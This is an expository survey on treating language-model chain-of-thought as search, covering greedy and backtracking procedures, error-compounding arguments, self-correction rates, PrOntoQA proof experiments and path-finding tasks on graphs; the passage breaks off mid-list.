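# Chain-of-thought as a search procedure: greedy steps, backtracking and the limits of sequential reasoning

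## What it means to treat a chain of thought as search

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network takes all the text so far as input and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Each run, called a forward pass, goes through the same fixed number of layers whether the question is easy, hard or unanswerable. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, pointed out in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that the computation a model can use on an answer therefore grows with the number of tokens in the answer, regardless of the question's difficulty.

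A model can get around this by writing more before it answers. In 2022 a team at Google showed that models prompted to produce step-by-step solutions could solve problems that had seemed beyond them, as Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* recounts. The intermediate text is called the chain of thought, and a particular chain that someone studies is called a reasoning trace. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These chains often contain false starts, second attempts and remarks such as "wait, that is wrong".

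Several groups of researchers define a chain of thought as a search. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) describes reasoning as a series of states, where a function $f_t$ turns the state $s_{t-1}$ into $s_t$ and the process halts at the first state that passes a test. The paper counts this as search because the choice of each step and the decision to stop both depend on the results of earlier steps. A single forward pass has a fixed depth, so it cannot run such a loop for as long as a problem needs, a limit that complexity theorists have made precise. A model that writes out its steps can keep the loop going, because each pass reads the results of the passes before it.

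### States, moves and traces

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) defines a problem as a tuple $(S, T, s_0, G)$, a definition that fits most of the experiments in this field. $S$ is the set of all possible states, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $G$ is the set of goal states. The function $T(s', s)$ equals 1 if state $s$ can follow directly from state $s'$, and 0 otherwise. A trace is a finite sequence of states, and it is valid if $T$ equals 1 for every transition in it.

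In one small puzzle, the task is to make 10 from the numbers 2, 3 and 5, using each exactly once, with the four arithmetic operations and only whole, non-negative results. A state is the collection of numbers still available. The start is {2, 3, 5}, the goal is {10}, and a move replaces two of the numbers with their sum, difference, product or quotient. No division of the starting numbers gives a whole result, so there are nine possible first moves, and only three of them (2+3, 2+5 and 3+5) can lead to 10.

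Of the six, the most tempting move is to multiply 2 by 5, which gives 10 at once but leaves the 3 unused. From {3, 10} the only possible results are 13, 7 and 30. Each of these is a dead end, which Lu and colleagues define as a non-goal state with no unexplored state directly reachable from it. Once a solver has explored all three, {3, 10} is a dead end too, and the only useful step is to backtrack to {2, 3, 5} and try another branch. No arithmetic operation leads back to an earlier state, so a trace that backtracks is valid only if $T$ also permits such a return. Adding 2 and 3 then gives {5, 5}, and 5 + 5 = 10 solves the puzzle.

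The starting state here is a branch point because it allows several valid moves, some of which don't lead to the goal. The puzzle also needs lookahead. At the first move, {5, 5} looks no better than {3, 10}, and a solver has to go one step further to see which is better.

### The same puzzle under four procedures

| Procedure | States in the order visited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy linear search | {2, 3, 5}, {3, 10}, {7} | Ends at 7 |
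| Depth-first search | {2, 3, 5}, {3, 10}, {13}, back, {7}, back, {30}, back to the start, {5, 5}, {10} | Finds 10 |
| Breadth-first search | {2, 3, 5}, then all nine two-number states, then the states that follow from them | Finds 10 in the second layer |
| Parallel sampling | Separate chains, for example one ending at {7}, one at {13}, one at {10} | One chain in three finds 10 |

Greedy linear search takes the step that looks best and never revisits that choice. Depth-first search makes the same bad first move but recovers from it, producing a trace of ten entries where the direct solution needs three. It has to store the current path and the untried options along it. Breadth-first search doesn't depend on a good first move, but it must store every open branch at once, which means nine states here and about 3.5 billion after ten levels with nine options each. Beam search reduces that number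 by keeping only the few highest-ranked states in each layer. If the ranking favours states that already contain a 10, a narrow beam discards {5, 5} and fails just as the greedy solver did.

Parallel sampling carries no information from one attempt to another. If one chain in five begins with 2+3 and finishes correctly, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent chains succeeds is $1 - 0.8^k$, which is 89% for ten chains. A verifier must then pick out the successful chain, and for an arithmetic puzzle it can be a few lines of code. Sampling several chains and selecting one with a verifier is known as best-of-n.

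A single chain of thought can carry out any of the first three procedures in writing. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, treat a trace as a search tree written out in a line, where each entry expands a node, evaluates a child, prunes a dead end or goes back to a pending node. They trained small models on breadth-first and depth-first traces of Countdown, a number game like the puzzle above. An outside program can also manage the search tree and call the model only for single steps.

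### Greedy tokens and greedy steps

The word "greedy" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) describes greedy decoding as outputting the most likely token given the context, whereas ordinary sampling draws at random from the predicted probabilities. Greedy search means committing to the reasoning step that looks best, and each step may take dozens of tokens.

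Greedy decoding and greedy search can each occur without the other. A model that always picks the likeliest next token can still backtrack. For example, it may write that 2×5=10 leaves a 3 over, that this cannot work, and that 2+3 is worth trying. A model that samples its tokens at random may open with 2×5 in many different wordings and never backtrack from it. Greedy decoding does rule out sampling different chains in parallel, since the same prompt yields the same chain each time.

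In ordinary generation, a model cannot delete a token it has written, but it can withdraw a claim. If it writes "2×5=10, so start there", that line stays in the context, but a later line can retract it, and the next forward pass takes both lines as input. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes each generated token as a causal commitment and infers that the model itself cannot roll back an early error, but that inference holds only for tokens.

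Withdrawing a claim is slightly less effective than erasing it, because the model has to reconstruct the earlier state from the text and the abandoned attempt still influences what follows. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested for this influence by giving models a long task over many turns, planting wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, and measuring accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were, and larger models were no less susceptible. Reasoning models, which wrote out their thinking before each answer, did not show the effect.

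### The argument that errors compound

LeCun's best-known objection to language models starts from the same irrevocability. Every token, he said in the 2024 interview, has some probability of taking the text out of the set of reasonable answers. If those errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption", the chance of still being inside the set falls exponentially with length. For an error probability $e$ per token and an answer of $n$ tokens,

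$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

LeCun was still presenting the formula at a New York University seminar in September 2025. He wrote on his slides that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate, and every 700 tokens at 0.1%. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens and still reach correct answers, so at least part of the formula does not apply to them.

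Miranda accepts the algebra but says it applies only if the error rate is the same at every position, the errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) make a further condition explicit in their version, which is that there is only one correct response and the output must match it token for token. Even the puzzle above fails to meet that condition, because it has three good first moves and each can be phrased in many ways.

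The repair condition matters most for search. If a problem has 20 branch points and a model takes a good branch at each one 95% of the time, it succeeds without recovery with probability $0.95^{20}$, about 36%. If the model also notices and repairs 90% of its wrong turns before moving on, the chance of a lasting error at each branch point drops from 5% to 0.5%. The probability of success then rises to $0.995^{20}$, about 90%, even though the model's first guesses are no better.

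Repair may also come late, several steps after the mistake. Miranda proposes a chain with two conditions, on track and off track, and a probability of getting from each to the other. If a chain on track goes wrong with probability $e$ per step and a chain off track recovers with probability $r$, the probability $P_t$ of being on track after $t$ steps obeys

$$P_{t+1} = (1-e)P_t + r(1-P_t),$$

which settles at $r/(e+r)$. With $e$ at 5% and $r$ at 50%, that is 91% for a chain of any great length. Setting $r$ to zero gives LeCun's formula back. The exponential collapse thus comes from the assumption that $r$ is exactly zero, and writing one token after another does not force that.

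### How often models actually recover

People in the early debate disagreed about whether a model trained on human text would recover from its mistakes at all. One participant quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an online essay, pointed out that books rarely contain the sort of blunder a model makes, let alone its correction. A model that has wrongly written that a queen was captured will continue as if it were true. Teaching a model to correct itself by imitation, the argument went, would require a collection of model mistakes and their corrections many times larger than the internet. Another participant replied that models already revised wrong answers when they reasoned in writing, so the probability of error could go down as well as up. Reinforcement learning has since weakened the argument about data, because the model's own attempts contain its mistakes and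 training rewards the attempts that still end correctly.

Measured recovery rates are well above zero and, in small models, well below 90%. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label the reasoning failures in 15,282 traces from 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, then counted how often a trace with at least one failure still ended in the right answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, this happened in 40.8% of such traces from reasoning models and 17.8% of those from ordinary instruction-tuned models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, reasoning models recovered less often, in 11.1% of such traces compared with 24.5% for instruction-tuned models. These rates describe whole traces, so they do not translate directly into repairs per wrong turn. As a rough guide, repairing 40% of wrong turns would raise the success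 rate on the 20-branch problem from 36% to 54%.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted errors such as 3+4=6 into models' reasoning and let the models continue. Qwen3-4B reached a correct conclusion within its reasoning in 42.7% of cases on school word problems and 81.9% on MATH-500. Three models of the DeepSeek-R1 family corrected the error in writing less than 6% of the time on the word problems, yet gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the error remained in the trace. The effect persisted in tests of whether the models had memorised the answers or were ignoring the trace. This makes it harder to read traces as a record of search, since the models evidently make some corrections without writing them down.

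Models probably recover more easily from planted errors than from their own. When Phan and colleagues left the reasoning unaltered, at most 1.9% of runs had a wrong chain followed by a right answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that when a reasoning model's first step was wrong, its final answer usually was too, and concluded that people had overstated the models' capacity for self-correction. Models seem to fail largely because they don't notice their errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) studied four families of small open models and found that inserted expressions of doubt steered them away from wrong paths, but that the models rarely flagged errors on their own. Even when told where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

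### Errors that cluster

The other assumptions also fail, and not always in the model's favour. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens carry real risk, because grammar and context settle the rest. It replaces the formula with $(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$, where $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key. If a chain of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each 95% likely to be correct, and the others carry no risk, it succeeds 36% of the time. With a uniform 1% error rate, it would have almost no chance. How quickly the success rate decays depends on how quickly $k$ grows with length. The paper's account of that growth is a hypothesis, since nobody had yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

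Concentrating errors in a few steps does not by itself make a chain more likely to succeed. A hundred steps with an average error rate of 1% succeed 37% of the time if the risk is spread evenly, and 25% of the time if two steps carry a 50% risk each and the rest carry none. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such high-risk steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places. The model was given the solution strategy and produced each move in a separate call that showed only the current position. Most moves were almost always right, but on a few the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini exceeded 50%. Majority voting did not correct these moves, because the samples agreed on the same wrong one. The set-up gave the model no way to recover from a mistake, and o4-mini failed beyond 11 pieces a side. Letting it play eight moves ahead at points of disagreement, so that a bad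 move could lead to a visible contradiction, raised the limit to 13.

A solver that backtracks properly can still fail if it sometimes overlooks a branch. Lu and colleagues model this on a binary tree of depth $d$ with $m$ solutions, where the solver keeps the needed branch at each decision with probability $q$. They put its chance of success at $1-(1-q^{d-1})^m$. For $q$ of 95%, a depth of 21 and a single solution, this is again 36%. With ten solutions it is 99%. A model that searches this way looks faultless on problems with many solutions but fails abruptly on deeper ones with few.

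### Chains with nothing to search

Many chains of thought have no branch points, and describing them as search adds nothing. Quanta Magazine gives the example of adding two 20-digit numbers by the school method, column by column from the right. Each step has one correct continuation, so any error is a mistake in calculation.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then a series of words, and keeps a running sum. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B got the first step right almost every time, but its accuracy on the whole task fell below 50% within 15 turns. If accuracy per step is a constant $p$ and errors are never corrected, success drops to a level $s$ after $\ln s/\ln p$ steps, so raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% moves the 50% mark from about 69 steps to about 693. Written reasoning made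 a larger difference than this tenfold increase. When asked to do many steps in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning failed at four steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 in 2025.

Most traces mix the two kinds of work, and you can't tell from a wrong final answer which kind failed. A model that gets the 2, 3, 5 puzzle wrong may have stuck with 2×5, which it can fix by backtracking to another branch, or it may have chosen 2+3 and then added wrongly, which it can fix by recalculating.

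### The main positions

LeCun thinks the problem lies in reasoning through text itself. He thinks a system should search for its answer by optimisation in a space of abstract representations, and turn the result into words only afterwards. He considers generating many texts and keeping the best a hopelessly wasteful substitute.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the flaw lies in training. When errors compound, a model may fail to carry out a plan it has learned, but a wrapper that checks and backtracks could still extract that plan. In ordinary training, however, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, and on some problems it may then never learn the decisive first step, in which case no wrapper can help.

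Nwadike and colleagues argue that the written sequence makes variable-length search possible. Theoretical work described in Quanta Magazine supports them, although proving that a network could solve a problem does not show that training will find the solution. Committing to one step at a time can also reduce error. In a model by Nadgir and colleagues, the error of a single choice among $N$ answers grows as a power of $N$, so three successive choices among ten options each can produce less error than one choice among a thousand, but past a certain depth further steps increase the error.

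Lu and colleagues think current models explore unsystematically, and that longer chains of thought do not fix this. Sinha and colleagues attribute many failures in long tasks to execution errors, which become less frequent with larger models and more written reasoning.

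## Short logical proofs: valid steps in the wrong direction

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced a dataset called PrOntoQA to distinguish invalid inferences from valid ones that lead down the wrong branch. A program generates each question together with its proof, so another program can check every sentence a model writes. In September 2022, Saparov and He tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT on the dataset. Neither was a reasoning model, so the prompt included eight solved examples to get them to write chains of thought.

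### From an ontology to a question

The generator begins with an ontology, which here means a line of 3 to 10 concepts, each a subtype of the next. Cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and so on. A concept can also have a property, so carnivores are not herbivorous. The generator places an individual in one of the concepts ("Fae is a cat") and walks up the line for a fixed number of steps, or hops. Every hop applies one rule of deduction, modus ponens:

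$$f(a)\ \text{ and }\ \forall x\,(f(x)\rightarrow g(x))\ \text{ give }\ g(a).$$

If Fae is a cat and all cats are carnivores, then Fae is a carnivore. A simple grammar turns each link of the ontology into an English sentence, and the last fact on the walk through the ontology, or its negation, becomes a true-or-false question.

InstructGPT could get nearly every answer right in an early version of the test, because only one sentence mentioned the property being asked about, and its wording revealed the answer. Saparov and He therefore added a distractor, a sentence that gives an unrelated concept the opposite property. They also replaced the real concepts with invented ones such as "wumpus", so that a model could not recall the answer from training. For comparison, they kept some "true" ontologies with real facts and made "false" ones in which, for example, all mammals are cats.

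### Sorting the written steps

The grammar is simple enough to run backwards. A parser converts each sentence of the model's chain of thought into a logical formula, and the program checks whether that formula follows from the context and the earlier steps. It then sorts the step in three ways:

- **Validity.** A strictly valid step needs only the rule used in the example proofs. A broadly valid step needs an additional rule, such as one that joins two general statements into a third. Any other step is invalid.
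- **Atomicity.** An atomic step applies a rule exactly once.
- **Utility.** A misleading step starts from premises in the correct proof and arrives at a conclusion outside it.

Suppose the question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. The correct proof goes from cat to carnivore to not herbivorous.

| Step the model writes | Validity | Atomic? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fae is a carnivore", after "Fae is a cat" | Strict | Yes | Correct |
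| "Fae is not herbivorous", straight after "Fae is a cat" | Strict | No | Correct |
| "Fae is a mammal", after "Fae is a carnivore" | Strict | Yes | Misleading |
| "Every cat is a mammal" | Broad | No | Misleading |
| "Every carnivore is a cat" | Invalid | | |

"Fae is a mammal" is true and follows from one application of the rule, but it doesn't help answer the question. "Fae is a carnivore" was a branch point, and the model took the wrong valid step from it. Only the step that leaves the proof counts as misleading. If the model then writes that Fae is a vertebrate, that step starts from a premise already outside the proof, so even a long detour adds only one misleading step to the count.

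### What InstructGPT got wrong

Saparov and He tested 48 combinations of model, ontology, sentence order and proof length (1, 3 or 5 hops), with 400 questions in each. Only the largest InstructGPT model did better than chance, and the main results are for that model.

On five-hop questions about invented concepts, about 93% of the large model's steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid (the published shares add up to slightly more than 100%). In its failed proofs, the first error was most often a strictly valid, atomic, misleading step. Smaller models more often went wrong first by making an invalid step or skipping one. So as models grew, single deductions became reliable and choosing among them became the main source of error. The large model sometimes returned to the correct proof after a misleading step, but the longer it had been away, the less likely it was to return.

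In one failure printed in the paper, the question was whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. The model correctly derived that Alex is a dumpus, and the context stated that no dumpus is hot. Instead of using that sentence, the model took a detour through vumpus and continued up to numpus, the top of the ontology, where no rule led further. It then invented a rule that numpuses are jompuses. Jompus was the lowest concept in the line, so the model climbed through part of the ontology again and reached zumpus for the second time. From there it concluded that Alex is feisty and answered "True".

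Accuracy was much higher when the ontology was true, and it did not fall between three hops and five, apparently because the model could skip steps using what it already knew. Sentence order mattered more as proofs grew longer. The paper reports that accuracy "fell to chance" with five hops and the sentences in the reverse of proof order, meaning the 50% that guessing earns on a true-or-false question. But according to the appendix, 54.5% of the proofs in this setting were correct, and a model that was guessing would not write a complete five-step proof that often. A solver with an independent 89% chance of getting each hop right would get about the same share of proofs right.

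### Worked searches and majority voting

Since the model occasionally recovered from misleading steps by itself, Saparov and He tried to teach it to do so. They replaced the direct proofs in the prompt with examples of depth-first search that took misleading steps and then backtracked. On 100 questions in the hard setting (five hops, invented concepts, reversed order), the model produced correct proofs 55% of the time, compared with 54.5% when the prompt contained direct proofs. With so few questions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

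They also tried a form of majority voting called self-consistency. The model sampled 40 chains of thought per question, and each chain $s$ received the weight

$$w(s)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{j}\log p(s_j\mid s_1,\dots,s_{j-1})\Big),$$

which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Chains that parsed to the same proof pooled their weights, and the heaviest proof won. This gave 56%. On the questions it got wrong, the model tended to find the incorrect proofs more probable than the correct one. In a printed example about someone called Polly, a wrong chain averaged 97.8% per token and the right one 95.4%. Saparov and He concluded that beam search, which also ranks chains by probability, would not help either.

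That conclusion does not apply to every kind of parallel sampling. One of Polly's chains was a complete, correct proof, and a verifier that checked each step would have accepted it and rejected the others shown. On that question at least, voting failed to select the correct proof because it relied on the model's own probabilities.

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) added a search program outside the model. Meta's LLaMA-33B proposed deductions, worked out the resulting facts and rated its own steps, while a tree-search algorithm chose which branch to extend and returned to earlier ones when a branch looked poor. On 500 PrOntoQA questions of three to five hops, the share of fully correct proofs rose from 64.8% with a plain chain of thought to 78.8%. The questions used true ontologies, which made the test easier than the setting where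 InstructGPT failed. Some of the gain may also have come from the self-ratings removing invalid steps, not from backtracking.

### Does "greedy" describe the failure?

PrOntoQA contains almost no cases where greedy search fails because the best-looking step is wrong and only lookahead would show it. At each concept, a solver can either state the concept's property or move up to the next concept. It can answer every question by taking the step that leads to what the question asks about, if the context provides one, and moving up otherwise. When InstructGPT reached "Alex is a dumpus", the answer was one deduction away, and a greedy solver that compared its options with the question would have found it.

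The wrong turn also left the model with everything it needed. A deduction doesn't use up its premises, whereas multiplying 2 by 5 in the number puzzle with 2, 3 and 5 uses up both numbers. "Alex is a dumpus" was therefore still true and still in the text when the model arrived at numpus. Only twelve further facts about Alex followed from the context, and a model that had written down all twelve would have had its answer. The experiment shows that this model chose valid steps with too little regard for the goal and seldom went back to the ones it had passed over. It is weaker evidence about planning ahead, because the dataset hardly requires it.

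Sentence order also complicates the diagnosis. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave models proofs that required 12 rules and included no irrelevant ones. GPT-4-turbo proved 96.5% of the conclusions when the rules appeared in proof order, and between 76% and 84.5% in four other orders. GPT-3.5-turbo dropped from 30% to 2% or less. Chen and colleagues found that models tended to apply the rules in the order given, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they often made up a fact that let them use it. Complete reversal was the worst order for Google's PaLM 2-L, but GPT-4-turbo handled it better than a partial shuffle. Some of InstructGPT's trouble with reversed sentences may therefore have been trouble finding the next premise, which can occur even when there is no wrong branch to take.

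In *Steamroller Problems* (2024), however, a model labelled GPT3 scored 91% on one-hop questions about invented concepts and 88% on five-hop questions. Across the conditions tested, the number of hops made little difference until the questions included distractors. This fits Saparov and He's view that wrong options reduce accuracy more than length does, at least for proofs this short.

### Later models and harder proofs

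McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, compared leading models from December 2023 and August 2024 on PrOntoQA and concluded that progress had stalled. They then added models from June 2025, in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), and the newer models did better. On false ontologies with distractors and no special instructions, GPT-4 had answered 83% of questions correctly in 2023, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 94.3%, OpenAI's o3 96.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.7%. R1 wrote about 1,800 tokens per question, far more than a direct proof needs. However, these proofs had at most three hops, a length that InstructGPT had already handled well, so the study did not test the five-hop proofs on which InstructGPT failed.

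The original experiment was also limited to a single rule of deduction. Saparov and colleagues had meanwhile addressed this with their 2023 dataset PrOntoQA-OOD. According to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), it covers a complete set of deduction rules, including proof by contradiction, and proofs that combine several rules. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026), from Saparov's current group at Purdue University, reports that accuracy on the dataset fell as the correct proof grew longer.

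With more rules, finding the right plan becomes difficult, and newer models still sometimes got it wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes a problem with four premises about statements A, B and C, where the task is to prove both A and C. The solver needs to prove A first, by assuming that it is false and deriving a contradiction. GPT-5's account of its strategy begins with two implications between A and B and then derives C "from A", without having proved A. Unlike in InstructGPT's typical error, GPT-5 worked toward the right goal but assumed part of what it had to prove.

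Training can improve the choice of steps considerably. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, trained small Llama models on written traces of A\*, a search algorithm that ranks each option by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. They then applied reinforcement learning. On ProofWriter, the dataset that inspired PrOntoQA, a 3-billion-parameter model went from almost no correct proofs to as many as 93.5%, and it wrote few unnecessary steps. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model given only examples in its prompt, reached 79.6%.

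Huang and colleagues trained models to choose the next proof step in a single forward pass, without writing out a search. When they raised the required lookahead in small stages, Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. It reached only about 45% when trained on the full range from the start. Little of this skill carried over to PrOntoQA, which they had extended to longer proofs. There the larger Qwen3-1.7B scored 57.1% after staged training and 52.0% without the stages. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) found that reasoning models that do write out their search also fail abruptly once proof problems require enough lookahead.

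Models can fail at long proofs even when there is nothing to search. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on deduction problems written in the programming language Prolog. Every predicate had just one rule, so a solver never had to choose between rules or backtrack. All eight models did well on shallow problems, but most were close to the 50% chance level beyond a depth of 10. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 67% at depth 20. Depth understates the work, because a rule can have several conditions that each need their own proof. At depth 22 the median problem was 62,000 tokens long, and the proof used every rule and fact in it.

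As the problems grew, many of the models increasingly answered that the query was unprovable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable queries, citing a lack of support that was present in the context. To separate the effect of depth from that of length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about the same contexts of roughly 2,600 tokens. Accuracy was 85.5% when the answer was a single stated fact and 68.3% at depth 10. The same models had found a stated fact 99% of the time in a context of about 130 tokens.

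## Small transformers trained to find paths in graphs

A chain of thought that never backtracks succeeds only if it takes a good branch at every branch point. When nothing in the text separates the good branch from the bad ones, the model has to work out where each branch leads before it writes the next step, so the search happens in the forward pass rather than in the text. PrOntoQA hardly tested this kind of search.

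Several groups have studied search directly by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find paths in graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, which here have a direction. The nodes stand for states and the edges for moves.

### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a problem with a single branch point. A path-star graph has a start node in the centre and $d$ separate paths of equal length leading away from it. The model receives the edges in random order, the start node, and a goal node at the end of one path. It has to write out the path from start to goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three paths:

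- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

If the goal is 7, the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. Only the 8 is difficult, since every later node has just one outgoing edge. It is easiest to find by working backwards. The only edge into 7 comes from 2, the only edge into 2 comes from 8, and 8 is a neighbour of the start. But the model has to write 8 before 2 and 7, so it must trace the path back before writing any of these nodes.

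Ordinary training doesn't teach the model to trace paths back. At each position of a training answer, the model is given the correct tokens up to that point, a method called teacher forcing. When it learns to predict the 2, it already has the 8 and can look up the edge that starts there. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. The shortcut works for every node except the first. Once the model has learned it, only the first node still provides a training signal for tracing paths back.

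That signal is all or nothing, because tracing back takes a series of $l$ lookups, and a model that gets all but one right predicts the first node no better than a model that gets them all wrong. If the model could learn any of $c$ operations at each stage, the signal picks out only the one correct combination among $c^l$, which is one in 10,000 for ten operations and four stages.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 graphs per experiment. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about $1/d$ of the time, the rate expected from guessing among the $d$ paths leaving the start. To test whether the models had learned the shortcut of following whatever path they were already on, the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as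 the first step. In almost every setting, the models followed that path to its end nearly 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

On the path-star task, a program that checked the last node and retried after each wrong answer would need only about $d$ attempts, so Bachmann and Nagarajan's view that no wrapper can help is too strong. But with $n$ branch points in a row, each with $d$ options, the chance of guessing the whole path falls to $1/d^n$, and retrying from the start soon becomes impractical as $n$ grows.

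### Changing the training signal

When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the path in reverse, from goal to start, even models trained from scratch learned the task. In this order, a model can find each node from the previous one with a single lookup. The models could therefore learn the lookups, but whether they did depended on the order in which they wrote the path.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the original order but replaced the correct earlier tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This "teacherless" training removes the shortcut. In most settings the models could not fit even the training data, but by Frydenlund's count the method worked in 5 of 15 experiments. In a successful run, accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that the model had learned to work backwards.

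Later work found less drastic changes that do better. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict the next two tokens at every position. On stars with two paths, these models reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% however much data they had. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a model to predict its own later internal states and came close to 100% on every path-star graph they tried. They set the prediction horizon long enough to include the goal, which is not always possible when the length of a problem is unknown. Since the improved models still generate one token at a time when tested, these results support the view that the failure comes from training.

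### How far the failure generalises

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same failure occurs in richer tasks such as writing a story, where the author must settle the backstory before describing the conflict it later resolves. They did not test this. Later experiments suggest that the failure depends heavily on details of the set-up.

Frydenlund trained models to output only the first node, which leaves no later nodes for the shortcut to exploit. All 11 runs still failed at every number of paths tested. So learning from the first node alone is hard even without the shortcut, which does harm only by removing the training signal from the other nodes.

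Frydenlund's second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), made small path-star problems learnable with ordinary next-token training. Placing the goal anywhere along a path instead of always at the end was enough, as was mixing paths of different lengths, or training on certain trees and testing on stars. The first two changes leave the shortcut available. Frydenlund argues that all three supply easier problems whose solutions form part of the harder ones, so a model that can trace back two nodes has less to learn before it can trace back four. None of the changes kept working as the number or length of the paths grew.

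Frydenlund also doubts that planning is the hard part. In one variant, the model had to start by listing each path's first node together with its last. This requires following edges in a shuffled list but no choice between paths, yet only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models identified the first and last nodes but could not match them up.

The shape of the graph also matters. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tried binary trees, where every step is a branch point and the model can no longer infer the next node from the previous one. Ordinary training began to work on these trees and improved with more data and larger models, although predicting several tokens still did better in most settings. This advantage varied greatly on other problems. On 3-SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the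 model predicted seven tokens ahead. On Countdown, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

A model can learn even the original graphs if it memorises them. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained a model on the individual edges of one huge path-star graph and on full paths to some of its end nodes. The model then found paths to the remaining end nodes, though it had never seen those paths in full. Its internal vectors for the nodes reflected distances in the graph, so choosing the first step was close to picking the neighbour nearest the goal. The failure therefore occurs on new graphs that the model reads from its prompt, and even there it depends on training with one fixed path length and the goal always at the end.

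### Lookahead and the choice of training graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used more varied graphs. Their models receive a graph without cycles, a start node and a goal node, and output only the next node on a path to the goal. To measure difficulty, let $P$ be the path from start to goal, and let $S_i$ be the paths that leave the start and share no other node with $P$. The lookahead is

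$$L=\min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\},$$

where $|P|$ is the number of steps in $P$. A solver can identify the right branch either by following it as far as the goal or by following every other branch to its end, and $L$ is the length of the shorter job. In Frydenlund's example, $L$ is 3. If both wrong paths stopped after one step, $L$ would be 1, however far away the goal was.

Saparov and colleagues generated training graphs in three ways:

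- **Naive.** The generator places nodes in a row, links each to a few earlier ones, and picks the start and goal at random. The lookahead is usually 1 or 2 and almost never more than 6.
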